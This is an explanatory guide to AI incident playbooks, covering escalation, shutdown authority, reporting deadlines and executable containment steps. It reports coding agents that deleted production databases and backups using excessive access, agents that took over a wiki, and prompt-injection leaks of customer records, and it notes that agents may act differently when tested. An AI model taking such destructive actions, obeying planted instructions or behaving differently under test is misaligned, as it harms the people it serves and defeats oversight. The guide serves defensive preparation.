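# Tabletop exercises and incident playbooks for AI systems: what a working playbook requires and where tabletops fall short

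## What AI incidents, playbooks and exercises are

AI incident response means noticing when an AI system goes wrong, stopping the problem from spreading, restoring the service and trying to make a repeat less likely. Organisations prepare by writing down who will do what and by rehearsing. The written steps are usually called a playbook. The easiest rehearsal to arrange is the tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which people say what they would do in an imagined emergency, without touching any system.

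An AI incident is an event in which people have to intervene because an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, or because someone has attacked or misused it. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions by reading internal documents. An attacker plants an instruction in one of those documents, the assistant follows it as though it came from the company, and the reply includes another customer's records. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide by consultants at Deloitte Italy, points out that such a leak looks like any other successful request on the network, with no malware and no stolen password.

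An AI incident can also happen without an attacker. On 24 April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its entire production database (the live store of its customers' data) and the associated backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays the founder's account. A coding agent, an AI system that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, the copy of a service that engineers use for testing. It misused a root access token, which grants full access, and sent a single command that deleted the data in nine seconds. Companies outside the software industry are also exposed. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

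Some specialists would hesitate to call the PocketOS deletion an incident. The standard American guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only security events. It defines incidents as threats to information or systems "without lawful authority", or breaches of law or security policy, and all seven of its examples start with an attacker. An agent that the company itself deployed does not fit this definition well. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, also includes reliability failures. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is consistent with this broader definition, since the deletion was included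 simply because it harmed the company and its customers. The broader definition is more useful for writing a playbook, because if a company's response starts only when somebody suspects an intruder, nobody may be responsible for responding when its own agent wipes the data.

An incident response plan sets out, for the whole organisation, who responds to incidents and under what authority. A playbook holds the ordered steps, owners and decision points for one type of incident, such as an agent altering data outside its task. A runbook gives the exact technical procedure for one step of a playbook, such as the commands that revoke the agent's credential. Many teams call all three "the playbook". Nelson and colleagues suggest writing detailed procedures for the most common types of incident, plus the few processes that people may need in a hurry, rather than for every possible situation.

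The incident commander is in charge while an incident is open. An escalation path is the rule for who is told next, on what trigger and within what time. Containment stops the harm from spreading before anyone knows the cause. Rollback is a return to an earlier model, prompt or configuration that the team believes to be safe. Containment and rollback serve different purposes. At PocketOS, revoking the token would have contained the agent, but rolling the agent back to an older version would not have recovered any records.

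### The response cycle

NIST used to describe incident response as a cycle of four phases, starting with preparation and ending with a review that informed the next round. In April 2025, Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a cycle of six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They explain that when NIST published the old version in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organizations can't wait until it ends to apply the lessons. The six functions apply to any computer system. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds AI tasks to each.

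Govern, identify and protect go on all the time, not just during incidents. For the customer-service assistant, *govern* means that managers decide who may put a new model into service and who may take the assistant offline. Under *identify*, staff keep an inventory of the models, prompts and data involved, and work out what could go wrong with them. Under *protect*, engineers restrict which records the assistant can open, keep tested backups, and make sure that the system logs what it does.

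The other three functions cover the response itself. In *detect*, a monitoring alert or a customer flags an odd reply, and an analyst decides whether it meets the organisation's criteria for declaring an incident. In *respond*, the team judges how serious the leak is, contains it (by cutting the assistant off from customer records, for instance), investigates the cause, tells the people and authorities who have to know, and removes the planted instruction along with any others like it. A team that restores service quickly may lose the chance to watch the attacker or finish the investigation. In *recover*, engineers restore clean versions, check that the assistant behaves normally and return it to service.

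Improvement is part of all six. People feed lessons back as they learn them, and many teams also write a post-mortem, which describes the incident, its timeline and causes, and the changes that followed.

### What is different about AI systems

None of that cycle is peculiar to AI, and a good deal of ordinary incident response carries over. It strains in four places.

A language model will often give two different answers to the same question. This makes incidents harder to investigate, because investigators like to reproduce a fault before they explain it, and Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Responders therefore have to reconstruct events from logs of the prompts, the outputs and the agent's use of tools, and if nobody kept those logs, the evidence is gone. Fixes are also harder to verify, since one clean run proves little.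 Ordinary software has intermittent faults too, so this is partly a difference of degree. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the design of agents makes it impossible to test them as deterministic systems, which always do the same thing with the same input, and that better testing methods are not expected to change this. The paper adds that an agent may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so a rehearsal with a live agent may not show how it would behave in a real incident.

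AI systems are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a coding error can usually correct the faulty lines and ship a patch, but a language model that obeys a planted instruction has no faulty line to correct. Meghnagi and colleagues instead suggest indirect remedies: rewriting the standing instructions, tightening the filters, reducing the system's access, training the model further or moving to a newer one. Any of these can change the system's behavior in apparently unrelated areas, so the team has to rerun a standing set of test cases before going live again. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the weakness, which is unlikely with prompt injection. Still, many AI incidents partly involve familiar mistakes with established fixes, such as an access token with too many permissions.

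AI incidents can also happen too fast for people to intervene, since nobody can convene a call in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about a coding agent which, if the figures are right, deleted more than 450 files a second. Containing failures this fast depends on what engineers set up beforehand: narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and backups that the agent cannot reach. Nelson and colleagues already recommend that organisations consider automating some containment, while leaving human responders free to act by hand. People then deal with the damage, which at PocketOS meant a 30-hour outage. Other AI incidents develop slowly. A model can lose accuracy gradually as the world becomes less like its training data, and Meghnagi and colleagues open their guide with a prompt injection that has gone unnoticed for three weeks.

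Finally, no single organisation controls the whole system. The developer builds the model and the deployer runs it in a product or process, often with several other firms in between. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, published by Computing, names four companies in the PocketOS case: Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent that ran on it, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS owned the business that stopped working. Railway's service let a single command delete both the database and its backups. PocketOS could revoke an access token, but it could not retrain the model or change how Railway handled deletions. CoSAI observed in May 2026 that when an AI system causes harm, those involved start blaming each other almost immediately.

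Cloud computing raised this problem years ago, and the remedy Nelson and colleagues give for outside providers also applies here. The contract should specify who does what and who may act on whose behalf. AI adds a supplier whose product chooses actions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements, and response frameworks and playbooks suited to AI supply chains came third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, though the ranking came from the leaders they consulted.

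### From talking to breaking things

Emergency planners divide exercises into two types, based on whether people discuss a response or carry it out. The usual American descriptions come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In a basic tabletop, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the facilitator presents a fixed scenario and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, the facilitator adds new pieces of information, called injects, during the discussion. An inject might be a message that the assistant has now leaked a second customer's records. The participants decide what they would do, and the scenario continues from there.

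Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based, which means people perform their tasks, usually in real time and with real tools. A drill covers one task. A functional exercise puts the people who direct a response under realistic pressure, while the organisers simulate most of what happens outside the room, for example by playing the model's developer on the telephone. A full-scale exercise involves everyone.

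In all of these the emergency is invented. Software engineers also use methods in which something really breaks. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* separates exercises, which examine plans, from tests, which examine equipment. One of its sample tests is to cut the power to a system. That is an early relative of fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system and its operators respond. A game day is a scheduled session in which a team responds to injected faults. Chaos engineering is fault injection run as an experiment, with a prediction, a measured baseline and a limit on the damage.

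| Exercise | What people really do | What they only describe or simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss roles, decisions and messages | The incident and every action taken against it |
| Drill | Carry out one task, such as revoking a test agent's credential | The incident that calls for the task, and the rest of the response |
| Functional exercise | Direct and coordinate the response in real time | The incident, and usually the movement of staff and equipment |
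| Full-scale exercise | Carry out the whole response, across all the teams involved | The incident |
| Game day | Diagnose and repair a fault that the organisers have caused | The story behind the fault, such as an imagined attacker |
| Chaos engineering | Cause a fault and measure what follows against a prediction | Little or nothing, within the agreed limit on damage |

A more realistic exercise can take less time. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*, a planning table from an American hospital group, allows four to eight hours for a tabletop and two to four for a drill. A full-scale exercise takes a day or more.

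Tabletops are popular, but it is less clear what they can establish. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a manual for exercise planners, includes validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop, yet the outcome it lists for tabletops is a set of recommended revisions. It puts finding out whether "plans can be executed as designed" under drills. Participants in a tabletop may well discover that none of them has the authority to switch the assistant off, but they would have to run the shutdown command to discover that it fails or takes forty minutes.

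In emergency medicine, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes tabletops as low-pressure events that compress time, which helps people learn a new plan and meet the colleagues they will depend on. It cites earlier research in which exercises under pressure exposed errors that discussion and routine work had missed. Earlier studies provided little evidence on whether either kind of exercise improves the response to a real emergency. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people, mostly health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and concluded that exercises had improved that response.

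There is even less evidence for AI, and different kinds of evidence suit different questions. Expert guidance records what experienced responders think a playbook needs, while surveys and policy reviews can establish how many organisations have one. Reports from tabletops on AI incidents show which gaps people notice when they talk through a scenario. Finding out whether exercises change what people know or do afterwards requires studies that measure it, and most of the relevant evidence comes from outside AI. Live drills and fault injection can show whether a step works when someone performs it, and how long it takes. Records of real incidents are the only evidence about emergencies that nobody designed, but they cover only the incidents someone chose to write up.

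## Expert guidance on roles, escalation and messages

A playbook has to settle who does what, whom they call next and how soon, and what the organisation tells everyone outside the response team. Almost all the published advice on these points is expert consensus. The fullest sources are CoSAI's framework and the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The OWASP guide comes from a panel whose members expected to handle generative AI incidents themselves and had found little public advice on how to do it.

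Neither CoSAI nor OWASP cites evidence that its advice on people leads to better responses. CoSAI presents its division of roles as an example to adapt. OWASP's references are mostly standards, security research and news reports, and include no study of whether organisations that follow such advice do better. *Practical Incident-Response Framework for Generative AI Systems* comes closer to a test, with a playbook that was tried in simulated scenarios and reviewed by experts, but simulations can't show how it would work in a real incident.

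The advice may well be right. Much of it comes from ordinary incident response, where people have used it for years, and some of it, such as having a deputy, makes sense even without a controlled trial. But a team should probably treat a precise figure like "contain within 15 minutes" as a reasonable guess by someone experienced.

### Who decides and who acts

CoSAI sets out roles in a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart after the four roles a person can have in a task. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person has the final say and answers for the result. Consulted people give advice, and informed people only receive updates.

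| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
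| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

If the customer-service assistant starts showing people each other's records, under CoSAI's matrix the incident commander decides whether to take the model offline and an AI engineer carries out the decision. This split makes sense because the engineer is busy reading logs and may not know what else in the business relies on the assistant, while the commander may not know how to shut it down. It also gives everyone one person to ask. Otherwise, a group under pressure can easily lose ten minutes while each member assumes somebody else has the authority.

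Some of the matrix's assignments would cause trouble during an overnight incident. The team has to consult the lawyers before taking the model offline, even in an emergency. A playbook could fix this with one sentence letting the commander act first and consult afterwards. The commander is also accountable for declaring the incident, so a team needs a commander on duty beforehand rather than appointing one once an incident is open. The engineer both runs the technical investigation and is accountable for it, which is awkward if the engineer also built the system.

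The bigger gaps concern what happens when people are unavailable. The matrix names jobs rather than people, and has no deputies, night cover or rule for a commander who doesn't answer the phone. It also has no column for the company that supplies the model. CoSAI tells organisations to define roles, authorities and decision thresholds, so it presumably expects each organisation to fill these gaps, but one that copied the matrix into its playbook without adding to it would have a plan that works only in office hours.

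OWASP's guidance is more useful here. It calls for each contact to have a primary and a secondary phone number, an email address, a secure contact method, and a backup person in case they are unreachable. It also adjusts its advice to the size of the organisation. A company with fewer than 200 employees might have a team of five to seven people who each take on more than one role, with an outside security firm monitoring around the clock. A medium-sized company might rotate a weekly "model-on-call" duty among its machine-learning engineers and data scientists, and a large one might have regional incident managers who hand over to each other across time zones.

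A playbook that names a backup contact also needs a rule of succession. The engineer needs to know how long to wait before calling the deputy, and whether the deputy then has the commander's full powers or only takes a message. A rule like "if the commander has not answered within five minutes, the deputy is the commander until a recorded handover" would do. The five minutes is arbitrary, but a set limit stops people from waiting too long out of politeness.

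The two documents also disagree about who can switch the system off. CoSAI gives the decision to the incident commander. OWASP gives it to a "model governance lead", who also checks that models are documented and comply with policy, and who decides whether to roll back or use the kill switch. But OWASP's example chart makes the incident response team responsible for containment and a security lead accountable for it, and its suggested team for a small company doesn't include a governance lead. An organisation that borrows from both sources could end up with three people who each believe the decision is theirs, or with nobody who does. CoSAI's answer seems better for emergencies, because the commander is already running the rest of the response and a governance specialist is less likely to be available at night. The governance lead could still decide when to bring the model back into service.

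There is a case for not creating new roles. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argues that a large company with a working incident response playbook should add an AI procedure to it instead of building a separate process, and should choose the crisis commander the way it always has. He reasons that AI incidents often overlap with security, privacy and intellectual-property incidents, so a separate process would create confusion over which one applies. The existing process also already has a night rota. It may lack anyone who understands the AI system, so OWASP adds specialists to the ordinary team rather than replacing it. OWASP lists nine AI roles, which few companies could staff, but it accepts that one person may hold several and suggests calling out only a core team for most incidents.

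### How severity sets the clock

Severity levels connect the parts of an escalation path, so the analyst who spots a problem doesn't have to work out from scratch how large a response it needs.

OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions of impact and takes the highest score as the severity. In its example, functional impact scores 2, data impact scores 4 and nothing else scores above 2, so the incident is critical. An average would be around 2, which would hide a serious data leak because the system otherwise works fine. But when the highest score decides the severity, one badly drafted dimension can make minor incidents critical. If any exposure of personal data scores 4, executives will be woken up when someone's first name is sent to the wrong person, and after a few such alerts people will start scoring low on purpose.

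OWASP's example requires the team to start containing a critical incident in under 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore the service within eight. Executives must be told immediately. The example also suggests hourly updates for critical incidents and daily updates for high-severity ones. CoSAI tells teams to triage by severity, how far the harm could spread and regulatory exposure, and to match escalation to severity, but its general response plan has no comparable time limits.

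The table shows how the parts might fit together for the customer-service assistant. The containment limit and update interval in the critical row and the daily updates in the high row follow OWASP, and the rest is illustrative.

| Severity | Example of a trigger | Whom to tell, and when | Start containment within | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | The assistant shows a customer somebody else's records | Commander and executives, immediately | 15 minutes | Hourly |
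| 3, high | More than 50 blocked prompts from one address in ten minutes | On-call engineer immediately, commander within 30 minutes | 1 hour | Daily |
| 2, medium | Accuracy on a standing set of test questions falls below an agreed floor | Product owner, the same working day | 1 working day | Weekly |
| 1, low | One wrong answer that a customer noticed and ignored | The engineering team's queue | The next planned update | None |

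The trigger in the second row comes from a sample alert rule in OWASP's guide. The rule automatically suspends the attacker's access key and notifies the person on call. OWASP also says each alert should link to a runbook that names that person and lists the first hour's checks. The rule is much better than an instruction to "escalate serious issues promptly", because two people reading the rule would do the same thing.

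Scoring by impact can understate incidents involving agents, though, because the damage may still be small when the first alert arrives. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, has a simpler severity test based on whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed anything and whether the system is down. It also asks whether the incident is still going on and whether the agent has broad permissions. Those two questions seem right for a fast failure. An agent that has deleted one unimportant file, is still running and holds a root token deserves a high score even though it has done little harm so far.

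A playbook also has to specify when a time limit starts. A fifteen-minute target is demanding when measured from the first alert but can be easy when measured from the declaration of an incident, since the team controls when it declares one.

### Permission to switch it off

Suppose an alert arrives at 02:10 and the on-call engineer scores the leak as critical, so containment has to start by 02:25. The engineer calls the commander and then the deputy, gets no answer from either, and tries the lawyer whom CoSAI's matrix requires the team to consult. If the engineer waits five minutes for each of them, the 15 minutes run out while the assistant is still answering customers.

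The authority to shut a system down should be set out in writing before an incident. CoSAI lists clarifying who can disable or roll back a system among its measures for preventing a recurrence, which suggests that it expects teams to discover during an incident that this authority is unclear. Granting the authority in advance lets the person on call act when a stated trigger occurs, without asking permission, and tell the commander afterwards. The commander stays accountable but makes most of the decision earlier, by agreeing the trigger. For failures that take seconds, automatic cut-offs have to shut the system down instead.

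Managers may reasonably worry that junior staff will switch off something important over nothing. So it helps to compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *S* the cost of a shutdown that turns out to be needless, and *D* the extra damage from leaving the system on while the team investigates a real incident. If the alarm is real, the team will have to shut the system down sooner or later anyway, so that cost arises either way. Leaving the system on costs *pD* on average and switching it off costs (1 − *p*)*S*. Switching off is therefore the better choice whenever

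*p* > *S* / (*S* + *D*).

Suppose that an hour without the assistant costs £2,000 in extra telephone staff, and another hour of leaking records would cost £50,000. The threshold is then 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4%, so the engineer should switch the assistant off even if the alarm is very probably false. If the system helped to dispatch ambulances, and switching it off was as harmful as leaving it on, the threshold would be 50%, and a quick shutdown could easily be the worse mistake. OWASP similarly tells teams to check whether a model's outputs feed critical business processes before taking it offline.

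These numbers are invented, and none of the guides offers real ones. Nobody will estimate *D* well during an incident, so it makes sense to calculate the result for each system beforehand and write it into the playbook as a trigger. The formula also leaves some things out. Frequent false alarms do more harm than their outages alone, because staff start working around the safeguard. A careless shutdown can also destroy evidence. Hengesbaugh points out that prompts, session context and an agent's memory may disappear unless someone captures them first.

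The harm from a needless shutdown also depends on how much the team shuts down. The Isle of Man's centre advises making containment reversible. Its options include limiting the assistant to a smaller group of users, giving an agent read-only tools, or requiring a person to approve its more consequential actions. Each lowers *S*, so the team can act on weaker evidence. A sensible arrangement might let the engineer on call take any of these steps alone, and also take the whole system offline alone when a critical trigger occurs. Only the commander could order a full shutdown on suspicion alone.

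### Reaching the company that made the model

Most deployers will at some point need something that only the model's developer can provide, such as an explanation of why the model's behaviour changed overnight. CoSAI makes the developer responsible for the model's basic robustness, its safety training and the computers it runs on. The deployer is responsible for prompts, filters in its own application, legal compliance and incident detection, so it will often be the first to learn of an incident and will have to contact the developer.

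OWASP tells deployers to list named contacts at their model providers and cloud hosts in advance. During an incident, they should escalate to the provider's security and trust teams, ask for a detailed report, and demand the root cause and a timetable for fixes. If the provider's model or service appears compromised, the deployer should change its access keys immediately and suspend or limit traffic until it trusts the service again. OWASP also recommends reviewing the contract for notification duties, response times and audit rights, but only after the incident, which is too late to negotiate anything. Hengesbaugh sensibly wants AI incident terms in vendor agreements from now on.

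A small customer on standard terms, such as PocketOS, can ask a frontier developer for a root-cause analysis but is probably not in a position to "demand" one, and may get an automated reply. The playbook's containment steps therefore can't depend on the provider answering. The deployer needs to be able to cut the connection alone, and ideally to switch to another model or to human staff. The provider's contact details are still worth having, and sending a test message to its security address before an incident will show whether anybody reads it. During an incident, a message is more likely to get a useful response if it includes the exact model version, the times of the requests, and the prompts and outputs concerned, all of which OWASP already wants deployers to log.

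### What to say before the facts are in

Teams have to send their first messages when they know least about the incident. CoSAI says every playbook should contain pre-approved templates for messages to people inside and outside the organisation, so that nobody has to negotiate wording with the legal department during the incident. OWASP offers less guidance on messages than on severity. Its only template is an internal form with fields for the affected system, the time and method of detection, the impact, the suspected cause, the actions taken, the people notified and the next steps. For external communication, it recommends having one spokesperson, agreeing on how statements will be approved, and telling staff to forward all enquiries.

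An organisation can write most of a good first message in advance, since its structure doesn't depend on the cause. The message should plainly describe what people can already see, what the organisation has done about it, what it doesn't yet know, and when the next update will come. For the leaking assistant, a holding statement might read as follows, with only the times and the reason for the shutdown added during the incident: "At 02:20 we switched off our online assistant because it showed some customers' details to other people. We do not yet know how many customers this affects. We will post an update here by 08:00."

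Users also need to know what to do. With an AI system, this may include distrusting its earlier answers, so the template should have a space for the period in which those answers may have been wrong, and a way for people to get an answer checked. Restoring the service and apologizing does not resolve the incident if thousands of people are left with bad advice. OWASP retells the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer who had relied on it.

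*Staff* need the commander's name, a list of what is switched off, a substitute way of doing their work and a reminder not to delete anything. If an intruder could be reading the company's email, the message has to go over another channel. OWASP suggests setting one up outside the organisation's own systems, such as Signal or WhatsApp.

For *regulators*, the template should record when the organisation became aware of the problem, because legal deadlines can run from then. It should also identify the system and the people affected, describe the suspected link between the system and the harm, list the corrective steps so far, and state that the report is preliminary. The *press* can have the public statement and the spokesperson's number. The spokesperson shouldn't guess at causes, because a claim such as "the AI went rogue" or "this was human error" may have to be withdrawn within a day.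 Saying "We have no evidence that anyone misused the data" is also risky if the organisation kept no logs that could have shown misuse.

One person should keep a single record of the facts, and all four versions should be based on it. CoSAI's matrix makes the legal department accountable for external communications and the communications staff responsible for producing them. This guards against careless admissions but may delay an urgent warning to users, so a commander might want advance permission to send the holding statement as well as to shut down the system.

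### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. They mostly bind companies that build AI systems, and none of the rules in this table would usually cover an ordinary customer-service assistant.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
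| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Now |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The number of days allowed is a maximum, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. "Provider" also covers a company that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name, so some businesses that think of themselves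 as customers will have to report. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first, and to follow Article 73 itself if it can't reach the provider.

Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This doesn't appear to forbid an emergency shutdown, but an engineer who retrains the model to test a theory before anyone has contacted the regulator could put the company in breach.

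Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* records. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Since Article 73 addresses only providers of high-risk systems, its deadlines will probably have little effect before those dates. But Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of the high-risk duties, so a provider with a system already on the market should ask a lawyer before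 relying on that reading.

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

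It is often unclear whether an event counts as a serious incident under the Act. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that autumn. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* (European Commission) at least provides a form that a company can copy into its playbook.

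OpenAI seems to have dealt with the uncertainty by reporting anyway. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and in September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the episode met the legal definition, since nobody had died and critical infrastructure kept running. He points out that under the code of practice, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which reduces the risk of filing a needless report. Some risk remains, because a report invites questions about what the company knew and when. Still, it seems better for a playbook to have the legal team file when in doubt and label the report as preliminary.

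The American state laws apply to a small group of developers. SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour limit is for warning a public authority that can act on an immediate danger. New York's 72-hour limit starts when the developer learns of a safety incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Legislatures can change such dates, as the EU has just done, so a playbook should link to the current law and name the person who checks it.

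For the leaking customer-service assistant, the relevant deadline is more likely to come from older law. CoSAI points out that a leak of personal data from an AI system can trigger the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and US state breach laws, and that health, finance and critical infrastructure have their own rules. The EU regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the company discovers the leak at 6 p.m. on Friday, its report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday, so the lawyer who approves the report needs a weekend deputy just as much as the incident commander does.

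## Expert guidance on executable steps and recovery

Once the right person has answered the phone, they need steps they can carry out, but playbooks often leave too much for them to work out. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, tested this in ordinary cybersecurity, without AI. Twelve security staff used standard design frameworks to write two playbooks each, covering two familiar attacks, repeated password guessing and the misuse of a genuine login. Three outside experts judged about half of the playbooks not detailed enough for real use. One organisation then adopted the best-scoring ones, and the researchers staged three attacks there without warning. Experienced technicians coped, but the novice struggled. After the team redesigned the playbooks and the arrangements around them, novices did better in the last exercise.

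Only five people took part in those exercises, and one of the two novices in the last one had already been through the others, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result is still plausible, because a novice on night duty can't fill in a vague step from memory the way a veteran can. Most people who respond to AI incidents are probably still novices.

### What makes a step executable

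Suppose a company's AI support agent, which reads customers' tickets and edits their records, starts editing the wrong records. A typical playbook might have the step "isolate the model". CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection has a similar step: "Take the GPT or agent instance offline and trigger security review workflow." The engineer on call still has to work out which instance to stop, which account can stop it, and whether to end the program or only cut its access.

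A step is executable if someone who didn't write it could carry it out at 3 a.m. without having to ask anyone for help. That requires seven things.

| Part of the step | "Isolate the model" | An executable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | Five changes to records outside the agent's current ticket |
| Named owner | None | The support engineer on call, whose name is on the rota |
| Exact action | "Isolate" | Disable every credential that belongs to the support agent, using runbook 4 |
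| Access | None | The emergency administrator account, which this engineer tested this month |
| Time limit | None | 10 minutes |
| Check | None | The records system's own log shows no accepted change from the agent for two minutes |
| Fallback | None | Make customer records read-only for all software |

The check should look at the effect, not at whether the command ran. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise scenario about a very similar agent, an engineer goes to revoke the agent's credential and finds two with the same name. Disabling either one would produce a reassuring message, but the other would still work.

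A fallback also needs time to run. If the limit is ten minutes and the engineer tries the main method for all ten, the fallback starts late, so the step should give a time for switching to it.

This detail goes out of date. When somebody renames a server, any command that uses the old name stops working. That's a good reason to keep commands in a runbook that engineers update along with the system, and to try the steps out before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues even say that a procedure that works only on paper doesn't count as containment.

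### CoSAI's template and the CACAO format

CoSAI divides a playbook into six parts:

- the incident type, which describes the one kind of incident the playbook covers
- detection, with the alerts and reporting channels that would reveal it
- triage and severity, with the criteria for judging it and the people to notify
- containment steps, as a checklist of immediate actions
- eradication and recovery procedures, with the technical detail
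- a communication plan, with pre-approved messages

This is a decent table of contents, but the template has no place for each step's owner, time limit, check or fallback, so a team could fill in all six parts with steps as vague as "isolate the model". It also has no part for preserving evidence or for approving the system's return to service. CoSAI discusses both elsewhere in its framework, and a team would do well to add them as parts seven and eight.

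CoSAI also points to a stricter format called CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which the standards body OASIS published in November 2023, defines how to write a playbook as structured text that software can read and run. It lists eight types of playbook, including detection, mitigation and remediation, and eight types of step. Start and end steps mark where the workflow begins and ends, and an action step holds the commands. The other five run branches in parallel, choose between two branches, choose among several, repeat a branch, or call another playbook.

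A command can be code or an instruction to a person. In one of OASIS's examples, a person has to disconnect some machines from the network. Two lines of text set a 60-second time limit and specify the fallback step that the software moves to if the person hasn't succeeded by then.

OASIS doesn't require them, though, so a valid CACAO file can still be a poor playbook. An action step must have commands and an "agent", meaning whoever or whatever carries them out, but the owner, time limit and failure branch are optional. Whoever implements the standard decides whether a step succeeded, so an author who wants a proper check has to build it from a condition step that reads a log.

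None of the steps in CoSAI's six sample playbooks has a time limit or a failure branch. Five of the six use a "decision" step that doesn't exist in CACAO 2.0, and none fills in the required `agent` field, so strict software would presumably reject them all. People can still read them for the order of actions, but the prompt injection playbook ends when somebody logs the incident, with the AI agent still offline. One of the frameworks that Stevens and colleagues tested has a good rule against this: a playbook should end either in the state the organisation wants or at the trigger for another playbook.

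A small company probably doesn't need CACAO at first. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can run them, and tools may support only part of the standard. According to SOARCA's *Executable playbooks*, version 1.0 of that open-source tool handles only start, end, action and if/else steps. A plain document with a column for each of the seven parts provides most of the benefit. Machine-readable playbooks become more attractive when seconds matter, because software can run the right command without anyone having to look it up.

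### Containment by type of system

What the team should cut off depends on how the system is built. The containment column below follows CoSAI.

| System | What it does | Containment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Answers from the prompt alone | Check inputs, filter content, lower the temperature (the setting for how varied outputs are) | Attackers can reword a prompt to get past a filter |
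| Model with memory | Also keeps notes from earlier conversations | Isolate the session, reset the memory, purge the conversation history | Wiping the memory destroys evidence |
| Retrieval system | Looks up documents in an index before answering | Quarantine the data source, validate what the search returns | Someone has to find the bad document |
| Agent with tools | Acts on other systems | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, cut permissions to the minimum | Earlier actions may still be having effects |

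For an agent that also retrieves documents, CoSAI combines the last two rows.

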